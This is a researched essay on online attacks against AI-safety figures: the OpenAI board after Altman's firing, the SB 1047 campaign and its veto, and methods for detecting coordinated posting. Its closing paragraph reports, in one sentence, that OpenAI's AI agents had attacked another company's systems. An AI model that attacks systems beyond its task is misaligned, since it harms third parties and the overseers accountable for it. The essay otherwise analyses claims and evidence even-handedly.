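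The charge of infiltration was false, or at least nobody has produced evidence for it in three years. The e/acc account Jezos is the clearest case of someone stating it as fact, while Armstrong qualified it with "if". Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor with no known e/acc affiliation, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering the benefits of AI. This was a harsh opinion about the directors' motives, and he went too far in treating those motives as settled.

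Altman's own camp seems to have promoted the same story. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, recounts the video calls from Altman's house after the firing. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who later became OpenAI's policy chief, described the dismissal as a coup by rogue effective altruists and urged an aggressive social media campaign. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes the investigation on the "government-in-exile" and "war room" that Altman set up at the house.

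If this account is accurate, someone who saw an unlabelled post about an EA coup that weekend could not tell whether it came from an accelerationist, an employee, an investor or a publicist. Lehane's advice to run a campaign does not prove that anyone ran one, and nothing connects the advice to the e/acc accounts. Jezos and Andreessen had been attacking effective altruists for a long time and would probably have done so that weekend without being asked.

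### Spies, hackers and a secret breakthrough

The most damaging claim about a director came on 27 November from Geoff Lewis, founder of Bedrock Capital, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. On the business channel CNBC, he called Toner "a lovely human being" and then said he would like to know whether she was an agent of the Chinese Communist Party.

He offered no evidence. Business Insider India explained that Toner had lived briefly in Beijing as a research affiliate of an Oxford University centre while she studied China's AI industry. Earlier in 2023 she had argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that China depended heavily on Western innovations and did not look ready to overtake the United States.

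Lewis phrased this as a question, but a viewer who had never heard of Toner would learn that she had helped to fire Altman and that an investor thought she might be a spy. On the scale from criticism to threats, this is a smear. Lewis had a financial interest in the company and no known connection with e/acc.

Altman was the target of an equally baseless story about China. An anonymous user of Blind, a message board for technology workers, claimed that OpenAI had secretly bought training data from Chinese hackers, that American intelligence had found out, and that the board had fired Altman as a result. A TikTok video repeating the claim passed 150,000 views, as Covucci found in *Did a secret deal with Chinese hackers unearthed by the NSA get*. When asked for evidence, the account that posted the video answered, "trust me, bro". Those who spread the story appear to have been ordinary users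 with no stake in the AI safety argument.

A third rumour was that a secret breakthrough called Q* had frightened the board into acting. Toner called it "totally false" in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. The rumour made the directors look more far-sighted than they were, but it too presented a dispute about honesty as one about fear of AI.

### Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever compared

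All four directors voted to remove Altman, but their critics did not treat them alike.

| Director | Part in the dismissal | Ties to effective altruism | Hostile remarks about them personally | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Yes | An investor's suggestion that she might be a Chinese agent; an anonymous accusation of lying in 2024 | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Yes | Backlash that the press mentioned but did not quote | Left the board |
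| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it and most likely asked for the memo | Press reports of ties | A commenter's claim that he wanted to protect a competing product | Stayed on the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Wrote the memo, voted for the dismissal, then changed sides | Unclear | A columnist's jokes about cult-like behaviour | Left the board, and the company in 2024 |

The outcome looks bad for the women. Fortune (2023) noted that only men now led and governed the world's top AI developer. The technology site VentureBeat observed that the first headlines had focused on the reported EA ties of Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, yet only D'Angelo kept his seat. He was apparently also an outsider with EA ties, so that alone does not seem to explain why the two women lost theirs. He also ran a company with its own chatbot business, which was an obvious reason to suspect him of a hidden motive, and at least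 one online commenter accused him of having one.

There are other explanations. D'Angelo's ties were looser than those of the two women, and his part in requesting the memo was not public in 2023, so angry posters could not have held it against him. Sutskever publicly apologised within three days and joined the revolt, so Altman's supporters then had little reason to pursue him. Before that, Roberts had also mocked him for leading staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and for burning a wooden effigy that represented a dangerous AI.

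Toner attracted far more named criticism than McCauley, although both women had EA ties, voted for the dismissal and lost their seats. The difference, which sex cannot explain, is probably due to reports of Toner's quarrel with Altman over the paper and to a remark that the staff letter quoted without naming her. She had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, but it was also the remark most likely to enrage 770 people whose jobs depended on the company.

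The evidence therefore supports the claim that one woman became the main target and that both women lost more than D'Angelo did, but not the claim that this happened because they were women. Four people are too few to separate the effect of sex from that of their other differences, and nobody has published a count of the abuse each received. None of the posts by e/acc accounts that Lichtenberg quoted are sexist, though sexist replies may have been common.

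### How Toner and McCauley answered

Toner replied on X soon after stepping down. She wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She wished the staff and the new board well and said she would keep working on AI policy, which she did.

Toner's first interview appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 7 December. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* that Toner said the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and that the problem had been a lack of trust, not AI safety. She declined to give details.

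In that interview, Toner also said that a lawyer for OpenAI had pressured her, telling her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties as a director unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic, though it may have been blunt legal advice. Either way, the warning was private and unrelated to the posts on X, and OpenAI would be to blame if the warning had made her resign or keep quiet.

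Toner waited until May 2024 to explain herself at length. She described her appearance on the podcast The TED AI Show, recorded that spring, as her first long interview since OpenAI's investigation of the affair had closed, which seems to partly explain the timing. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it outright, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and, after her paper appeared, had lied to other directors to try to remove her. *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, a Reuters report by Tong, adds that two executives had sent the board screenshots of what they called psychological abuse. Toner thought employees had backed Altman partly because others told them the company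 would collapse without him, and partly because they feared retaliation once his return looked likely.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her claims one by one and notes that Altman later seemed to accept the one about ChatGPT.

At about the same time, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell*). Hetzner called Toner one of the "ringleaders" of a coup, but thought that complaints from others, including Leike, made it harder to dismiss her account as sour grapes.

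Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine. They wrote that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents and had found that safety concerns did not require Altman's removal. They also played down the board's surprise at ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, they pointed out that the model behind it had been available for eight months and that OpenAI had released the chatbot as a research project. Taylor had already told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues".

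The exchange was more civil than the posts on X, but the two sides addressed different questions. Toner said the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Taylor and Summers replied that his conduct had not created a safety emergency, which she had not alleged. Their argument does count against Jezos and others who accused the old board of a safety coup in November 2023. If the pace of development played no part in the decision to remove Altman, as WilmerHale concluded, that accusation was wrong.

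### The anonymous post of 2024

While the two boards argued in The Economist, an anonymous account on X attacked Toner's honesty in a thread that got around 200,000 views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied to the thread and the new directors in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He thought the thread was wrong on every point.

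The anonymous author first argued that Toner could not have been surprised by ChatGPT, because programmers could already use the underlying model. Marcus replied that the surprise was the humanlike consumer product, and that a board should be told about such a product in advance. Taylor and Summers made much the same argument as the anonymous author. It is criticism, and not absurd, though Marcus has the stronger argument.

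The thread also claimed that Altman had never denied having a financial interest in OpenAI. Marcus pointed to Altman's televised Senate testimony, in which Altman said, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Equity is only one kind of financial interest, but most viewers would have understood Altman to mean that he did not stand to profit.

Finally, the author accused Toner of "outright lying". On the podcast she had said that the directors did not want the company to fall apart, but in 2023 she had said that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Marcus saw no contradiction between what the board preferred and what it was prepared to accept in the worst case. The directors gave way once nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which supports his reading. The quotations were real, but they do not show that Toner lied, and the thread would mislead readers who trusted it about her honesty.

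Marcus called the anonymous author one of Altman's "proxies" but gave no evidence that Altman or OpenAI had anything to do with the thread. He did not identify the account or describe it as e/acc, and its defense of Altman is not enough to classify it as e/acc. The 200,000 views do not amount to a pile-on either. The view count includes every time the post appeared on a screen, even for people who disagreed with it, and does not measure how many viewers went on to abuse Toner.

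### Whether the criticism was fair

Defenders of the attacks can say that four directors with enormous power made a drastic decision and refused to explain it. The directors risked the livelihoods of hundreds of employees, surprised their largest partner, and produced no written evidence when the staff asked for it. On this view, anyone who governs such an important company should expect scrutiny and ridicule.

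Much of this criticism is right, and people on the directors' own side agreed with it. Mowshowitz called the removal "massively botched". On an online forum for effective altruists, one participant described the board's behaviour as grossly unprofessional, and another wanted Toner and McCauley to explain themselves or step down. Sutskever, one of the directors, later testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, which is similar to what strangers on X had said more rudely when they called the directors amateurs.

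The defence covers criticism of the board's decision and the silence that followed. It does not justify inventing a motive and stating it as fact, still less suggesting on television that a director worked for a foreign government. The attacks on Toner also continued after she left the board and no longer had power over OpenAI. By the time of the 2024 thread, she was a researcher giving her account of events, and Altman was running the company.

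The board's silence did make it easier to invent explanations. Fortune (2024) wrote that the lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs", and that Toner's interview had changed that impression. In April 2026 Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* reported on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had compiled about Altman while at OpenAI. The board had some of this material in November 2023. If it had published even the story of the three GPT-4 additions, its critics would have had a specific accusation to argue about, although those who already saw effective altruists as infiltrators would probably have kept saying so.

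## Supporters of California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024, three months after Altman's dismissal. Its co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive non-profit Economic Security California Action. Anyone could compare claims about the bill with its text, whereas during the fight over OpenAI's board, nobody outside the boardroom knew why the directors had acted.

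### What the bill required

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would count if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model would also count if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

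Developers of such models had to guard them against theft, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

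The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million, the largest penalties would have been

$100 million × 0.10 = $10 million and $100 million × 0.30 = $30 million,

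and a court could add damages.

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May. Wiener's office reported that the Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and that the Senate's final vote was 29–9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, lists these votes as 48–16 and 30–9, a difference too small to matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

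### Objections to the bill itself

Much of the opposition was ordinary argument about policy. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) named three prominent AI researchers among the critics: Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Critics found the bill's language vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models. Ng thought the state should regulate harmful uses, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography, rather than the models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face sympathised with the bill's aims but pointed out that public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

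Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the state's chamber of commerce. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she also warned that companies might not release models in California, and noted that Meta had recently withheld some from Europe.

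Whether to regulate models or their uses depends largely on which harms one fears. If a law firm relies on a faulty chatbot, a rule for law firms can deal with it. But a terrorist who adapts a model to design a weapon will not obey a Californian rule about uses, so the developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten. Ng's position is reasonable for the first kind of harm but much weaker for the second, which the bill was meant to address.

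Li's best-known objection was that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down a model that strangers have already downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) finds this claim harder to dismiss than some others. A June amendment had limited the requirement for copies to those "controlled by a developer", but another clause still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators added the limit to that clause in the final version. Li was therefore mistaken about the bill's purpose, but its wording partly excused the mistake. Her claim that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models was weaker, since hardly any of them spend $100 million on training.

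Open-source developers still had something to worry about. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from an openly released model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company was careless to release a dangerous model. Existing negligence law may already create that risk.

Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, set out the investors' case in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would interfere with commerce between states, that its thresholds were arbitrary, and that it would catch start-ups. Some AI start-ups do raise more than $100 million, so Wiener overstated his case when he said that start-ups were not covered at all. The firm was also right that the version then under discussion set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. It did set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, though.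 If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost

$100 million × (3 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26) = $30 million.

The firm was wrong to conclude that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties applied to developers, whom the bill defined as those who had done the initial training or fine-tuning above the threshold. Legislators later added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which made this clearer.

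### The claim that founders could go to jail

In June 2024 Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Garry Tan runs, organised a letter in which dozens of founders opposed the bill. They wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The argument had been "parroted across the internet", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

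The claim grew out of a real clause. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of summaries of the bill's successive versions, shows that developers at that stage had to send a new state agency a certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, notes that perjury in California can carry up to four years in prison.

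To prove perjury under California law, prosecutors must show that the defendant wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false, so an honest mistake does not qualify. An engineer who tests a model carefully and certifies that the tests found no serious danger has not committed perjury, even if criminals later use the model in an attack. It might well be perjury, though, to find that the model could help build a weapon, hide the result and swear that no such result existed. A founder whose model fell below the bill's thresholds would not have had to certify anything.

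Legislators then removed the clause. In the final text, a senior officer signs a "statement of compliance", and the chapter on developers does not mention perjury. The chapter forbids false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but the remedy is a civil lawsuit. Several versions of the claim circulated, some much more accurate than others.

| Claim | Who made it | Under the text of June and July | Under the final text |
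|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a model to the new agency could mean jail for perjury | a16z | True if the developer lied knowingly | False |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Founders in Y Combinator's letter | False | False |
| The agency could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research | A critic whom Brookings quotes without a name | False | False |

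The wording in the first row comes from an interview that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published with one of its partners. The firm defended its concern about criminal liability in its August letter, arguing that executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody can measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. It said start-ups would pay lawyers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. Brookings grants that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause, though such charges are rare and convictions rarer. This was a good reason to redraft the clause, as legislators did, but it cannot justify telling founders that failing to foresee a danger was a crime.

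The jail claim is hard to place on the scale from criticism to threats because it was about a bill, not a person. It misled people and implied that Wiener wanted to imprison engineers, but it was not harassment. The claim is indirectly connected to e/acc, since Tan and Andreessen have both publicly supported the movement and each led an organisation that spread some version of it. But the founders who signed the letter may not have supported e/acc, and AI investors had their own reasons to oppose the bill.

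### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The campaign's main personal target, apart from Wiener, was Dan Hendrycks. He ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and advised Elon Musk's company xAI. On 2 July 2024 he testified for the bill before a legislative committee. On 16 July, Gray Swan, which Hendrycks co-founded, announced its public launch. The company sold tools for testing and securing AI models.

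By 17 July, people on X were suggesting that Hendrycks stood to profit from a bill he had helped to write. He replied that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm does, which would check whether a company had done what it said it had done, not whether its safety tests were good enough. He also wrote that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he took no part in any work of that sort.

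On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024), the technology publication that had defended Verdon against Forbes, published a report by Brandon Gorrell. Gorrell wrote that Wiener had approached the Center for AI Safety, which set up a lobbying arm that wrote the bill "in all but name", and that Hendrycks, a co-founder of the safety company Gray Swan, stood to gain from the market the bill would create. He called Hendrycks's replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". Even if an accounting firm did the audit, he argued, it would need data from a tool like Gray Swan's. He also noted that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while Hendrycks had described himself on X as an adviser.

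Pirate Wires later corrected its report's account of how the lobbying arm was formed and of the state's role in choosing auditors. The report's claim about authorship also went beyond its evidence. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's policy counsel, had said on a podcast that his group gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Groups that sponsor bills commonly help to draft them, and a sponsor can have a lot of influence without being the secret author.

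On 25 July, nine days after Gray Swan's launch, Hendrycks gave up his entire stake. The company said he was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity (Gray Swan, 2024). It took no position on the bill and said it was not, and would not become, a compliance auditor.

Alexander later wrote that "trolls" had tried to turn the stake into a conflict of interest, and that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity. He corrected the figure in a footnote, explaining that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was xAI equity Hendrycks says he turned down. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the passage about trolls. The objection was justified, since someone can ask in good faith whether an advocate for safety testing owns part of a company that sells it.

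It was fair to raise the question. When Hendrycks testified, Gray Swan was still operating in secret, so the public could not easily learn of his stake in the company. A law requiring the largest developers to test their models would probably have increased demand for testing tools, whoever did the audits. The divestment also suggests that Hendrycks and the company recognized the problem, or at least how it looked.

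The complaint is much weaker as an accusation of motive. Hendrycks had campaigned about AI risk for years before the company launched. The bill covered only a handful of very large developers, and under the July version their audits would not have begun until 2028. Someone who mainly wanted money would have had better options than a small stake in a start-up that might one day sell tools to those developers. His readiness to give up the stake also suggests that money was not his main motive, although he gave it up under pressure.

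Opponents had financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI firms. According to a report that Alexander quotes, Li had founded an AI company with the firm's backing and did not mention this in her article against the bill. If financial interests discredit an argument, these would discredit far more of the opposition to the bill than Gray Swan could discredit of the support. People on both sides should disclose their interests, and their arguments should be judged on the merits.

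None of this shows a pile-on by e/acc accounts. Gorrell quoted what Hendrycks wrote on X but not the posts he was answering, so the article doesn't show how many people attacked him, how rude they were or how they described themselves. Fortune (2024) likewise mentioned only "critics". The case does show that criticism on X and in one sympathetic publication, some of it deserved, could cause a target some loss within days. Hendrycks kept campaigning, and when the Assembly passed the bill in August, he publicly called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety".

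### Mockery and guilt by association

Goldman saw "snarky memes" about the bill on social media and quoted one post by an identifiable e/acc supporter, Tan, who replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of organisations with EA ties that backed the bill. The reply is mild mockery that encourages readers to dismiss the bill because of who supports it, but it is not abusive or false.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the same connection at much greater length in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He raised some serious objections to the bill, chiefly that it would make developers answer for crimes that strangers committed with their models. He then attributed Wiener's support to the influence of effective altruists. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given about $10 million to the Center for AI Safety and about $5 million to groups that want more housing built,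 one of which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills.

The grants to the centre are relevant because they show who funded the bill's most important sponsor. The housing grants show very little. Wiener had championed housebuilding since at least 2018, and a foundation that shared his view naturally funded the same cause. That does not mean he took instructions from it about AI. Ball offered no evidence of such a bargain and did not quite allege one, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that one existed.

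Critics also portrayed the bill as a plot by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave it qualified support, and only after legislators had accepted some of its suggestions. Alexander complained that opponents kept repeating the charge anyway.

Ball's views show how poorly the two-camp picture fits. He called the safety community's ambitions "toxic" during the campaign, but after the veto he described the AI safety movement as a long-term friend of technological progress and proposed compromises on audits, transparency and whistleblower protection. Neither article shows that he is an accelerationist in the strict sense.

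### Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future, a small new Washington non-profit, came closer to being a lobby for the accelerationist view. Its *About Us* page described a coalition of "entrepreneurs, technologists, and policy experts" formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its founders thought the public and legislators were just then making up their minds about the technology. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chaired the board.

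Its executive director, Brian Chau, took part in the campaign against SB 1047. He wrote an article for Reason, a libertarian magazine, about the backlash against what the headline called a "Doomsday-Driven AI Bill". He also signed an open letter asking Newsom to veto the bill.

The Alliance's outlook is close to that of e/acc. It expected AI to transform the world for the better and regarded fear of AI as a political problem. e/acc's founders similarly complained in the 2023 Twitter Space that predictions of doom did harm. But the Alliance's statement of purpose does not mention e/acc. Without evidence that Chau or Metzger publicly endorsed the movement, or that one of its founders helped set up, fund or run the Alliance, the group counts as an ally of e/acc on policy and not as part of it.

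The group's activity over SB 1047 was also unlike a pile-on. Writing an article and signing a letter under one's own name are normal ways to oppose a bill, and neither targeted a private person. Chau's public opposition is also not evidence that the group directed anonymous accounts.

### Threats against Scott Wiener

Wiener has received death threats for years, but the documented ones were not about AI. In 2020 the legislature was considering his bill to give judges the same discretion over LGBT teenagers as over others when placing people on the sex offender register. PinkNews' *Trailblazing gay Democrat threatened with ‘public execution’ by ‘homophobic, antisemitic’ trolls* reports that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory sent him death threats and that one published his personal information. In 2022 someone made a bomb threat against his home and his Sacramento office. Wiener told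 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he had received the threats because he supported LGBTQ rights and criminal justice reform.

Both episodes came before SB 1047, and the 2020 threats came before e/acc existed. They are not evidence about the movement, and listing them among attacks on AI safety figures would badly mislead readers.

It is unclear whether anyone threatened Wiener over SB 1047. He described the division over the bill as "toxic", but neither his open letter of July 2024 nor his statement on the veto mentions a threat. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because Wiener told KQED that he gets "a lot of death threats", and he may not announce each one or know which bill provoked it. There are currently no grounds for saying that an accelerationist threatened him.

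### How supporters answered

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered the two investment firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He went through their claims one at a time, called the one about jail "categorically false" and a "scare tactic", and explained what perjury is. He also disputed the prediction that companies would leave the state, saying the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He praised both firms, asked them for detailed amendments, and said he had received none.

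Wiener's reply to the lobbying was public and mostly polite. It may have spread the jail claim further by repeating it in order to rebut it. But he had little choice, because a founder who believed the claim would oppose the bill out of personal fear, and arguments about thresholds would not have changed that.

The article *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of making things up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower, predicted in The Nation (2024) that the bill would not hold back AI as its critics feared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), noted the "misconception" surrounding the bill and told open-source developers that they could "rest easy" about a kill switch. This assurance was a little too confident, given the loose wording that legislators still had to fix.

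In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies and promised to continue his efforts. Calvin called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble". A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower AI safety bill, SB 53.

Alexander's account came out soon afterwards and is partisan, since it relied largely on anonymous sources who had supported the bill. He wrote that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign had been "especially public-facing, confrontational, and dishonest" and had attracted most of the attention on Twitter. He also complained that a poll by the bill's opponents had used a loaded question. When people from both sides agreed on a fairer wording, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

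He proposed a neat test of the claim that the bill would ruin the industry. Prediction markets had given it a 33% chance of becoming law on the day before the veto. If investors had expected it to cut the value of AI companies by 10%, the veto should have raised their shares by about

0.33 × 10% = 3.3%.

The shares of four large companies that make AI or its chips rose by about 0.5% on average, no more than the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect serious damage to those companies. It is weaker evidence about start-ups and open-source projects, which have no share price, though Alexander argued that harm to start-ups would also have hurt the chip maker Nvidia.

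According to Alexander, some opponents of the bill were generous after the veto, while others, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, were less so. Some supporters hinted that the industry would face a harsher law next time. Alexander does not mention a party to celebrate the veto, and celebrating a political win would not amount to harassment.

### Whether online attacks caused the veto

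In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. None of his reasons concerned jail, Hendrycks or effective altruism. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

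Newsom's preference for looking at how people use AI is close to Ng's. If he meant what he wrote, the researchers' objections mattered more than the memes could have. Supporters doubted that he did. Alexander pointed out that hardly anyone had opposed the bill for being too lenient towards small models, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought it hopeless to let companies build dangerous systems and then try to restrict their uses. A poor argument may still be sincere, though governors sometimes veto bills for reasons they would rather not write down.

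Direct lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation. The NVCA (2024), the American venture capital trade association, wrote to Newsom on 12 September asking for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill, as did Lofgren and other members of Congress. Alexander put particular weight on Ron Conway, an investor and close ally of Newsom who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* also names Conway, but describes Andreessen Horowitz as the mastermind of the campaign. Alexander suspected that the firm was "maybe not the one with the most political clout". Neither account includes a record of what anyone said to Newsom. Supporters also lobbied, and more than 4,000 of them called his office in September.

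The timing of the votes does not show whether the online argument affected support for the bill. The number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine between May and August. The online argument grew louder over the same months, but trade associations also organised and the bill's text changed. Pirate Wires (2024) counted white papers, opinion articles, open letters and letters to Wiener within a single week in August. Both houses still passed the bill comfortably, after most of the mockery and all of the trouble over Gray Swan.

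False claims probably affected the wording of the bill more than its fate. According to Brookings, the amendments accommodated some opposition that was based on misconceptions. Opponents had said that developers would have to prove their models safe, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators changed the phrase to "reasonable care". They also removed the perjury clause, the basis for the jail claim, before Newsom considered the bill in September. The amendments had other causes too. Anthropic requested one of the largest changes, which prevented the attorney general from suing before harm had occurred or was imminent.

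Some AI safety groups see the campaign as the start of a pattern. In October 2025, Zeff reported on their complaints of intimidation by Sacks and OpenAI, and traced the history back to the venture capital firms that had spread the jail rumour. The rumour may well have frightened founders, but that does not show it frightened the bill's supporters. Wiener, Hendrycks and Calvin all kept arguing for the bill until the end.

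To separate the effect of online attacks from that of lobbying, a researcher would need the governor's correspondence and calendar, or testimony from his staff about what they read and whom they trusted. Even those records might not be enough, because the same people often lobbied and took part in the online attacks. Tan mocked the bill's supporters on X and ran the organisation behind the founders' letter, and Alexander describes him as one of the influential opponents with something like Conway's standing. If Tan helped to change Newsom's mind, he more likely did so in a private conversation than through a five-word post about effective altruists.

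## What collected posts and traced accounts show about coordination

In 2026 several journalists and campaigners collected public posts on X to find out whether the hostility to AI safety was spontaneous or coordinated. The most persistent was Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies and runs a publication called Model Republic.

### How investigators detect coordination

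Similar wording is the easiest sign of coordination to spot, because people who share an opinion seldom express it in the same sentence. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts whose operators hide behind false identities. Six defended the chip maker Nvidia with the same argument in nearly the same words. Another posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those, which suggests that the operators were hiding their location.

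Similar wording is weaker evidence of coordination when the words are catchy, because people on X copy jokes and slogans from each other all the time. It also rarely proves coordination on its own. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, pointed to suspiciously similar posts by over a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China, and concluded only that they "hint" at coordination.

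Timing is harder to interpret. If ten accounts attack an obscure researcher within five minutes on a quiet afternoon, it is reasonable to guess that someone told them to. If they do it five minutes after the researcher appears on television, each may have seen the broadcast and reacted independently.

Links can also suggest that accounts are being paid. A company that pays influencers by the click gives each one a link containing a code, so it can tell which influencer each reader came from. Someone who just liked an article would normally link straight to it. A stranger might copy an influencer's coded link, but dozens of strangers are unlikely to do this for one article after another.

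The best evidence of coordination concerns payment or ownership, such as a contract, a company filing or an admission, but even this has limits. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a Utah filing for Innovation Council Action, a group that wants less regulation of AI. Two of its three directors are senior executives at the venture capital firm David Sacks founded. The filing shows that the group is close to Sacks, but not that anyone told a particular account what to post.

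A sudden rise in hostile posts after a public event proves none of these things. Suppose that 50 people who dislike AI safety each post about it twice a week, which makes 100 posts. Then a warning about human extinction fills the news for a week, and each of them posts three times a day. The weekly total becomes

50 × 3 × 7 = 1,050 posts,

more than ten times as many, although no two of the 50 have ever exchanged a message.

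### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His thread had 173 million views within three weeks. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought Coxon had no idea of the reaction his thread would cause. Researchers had resigned over safety before, and hardly anyone outside the field had noticed. By September, though, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the public was paying attention.

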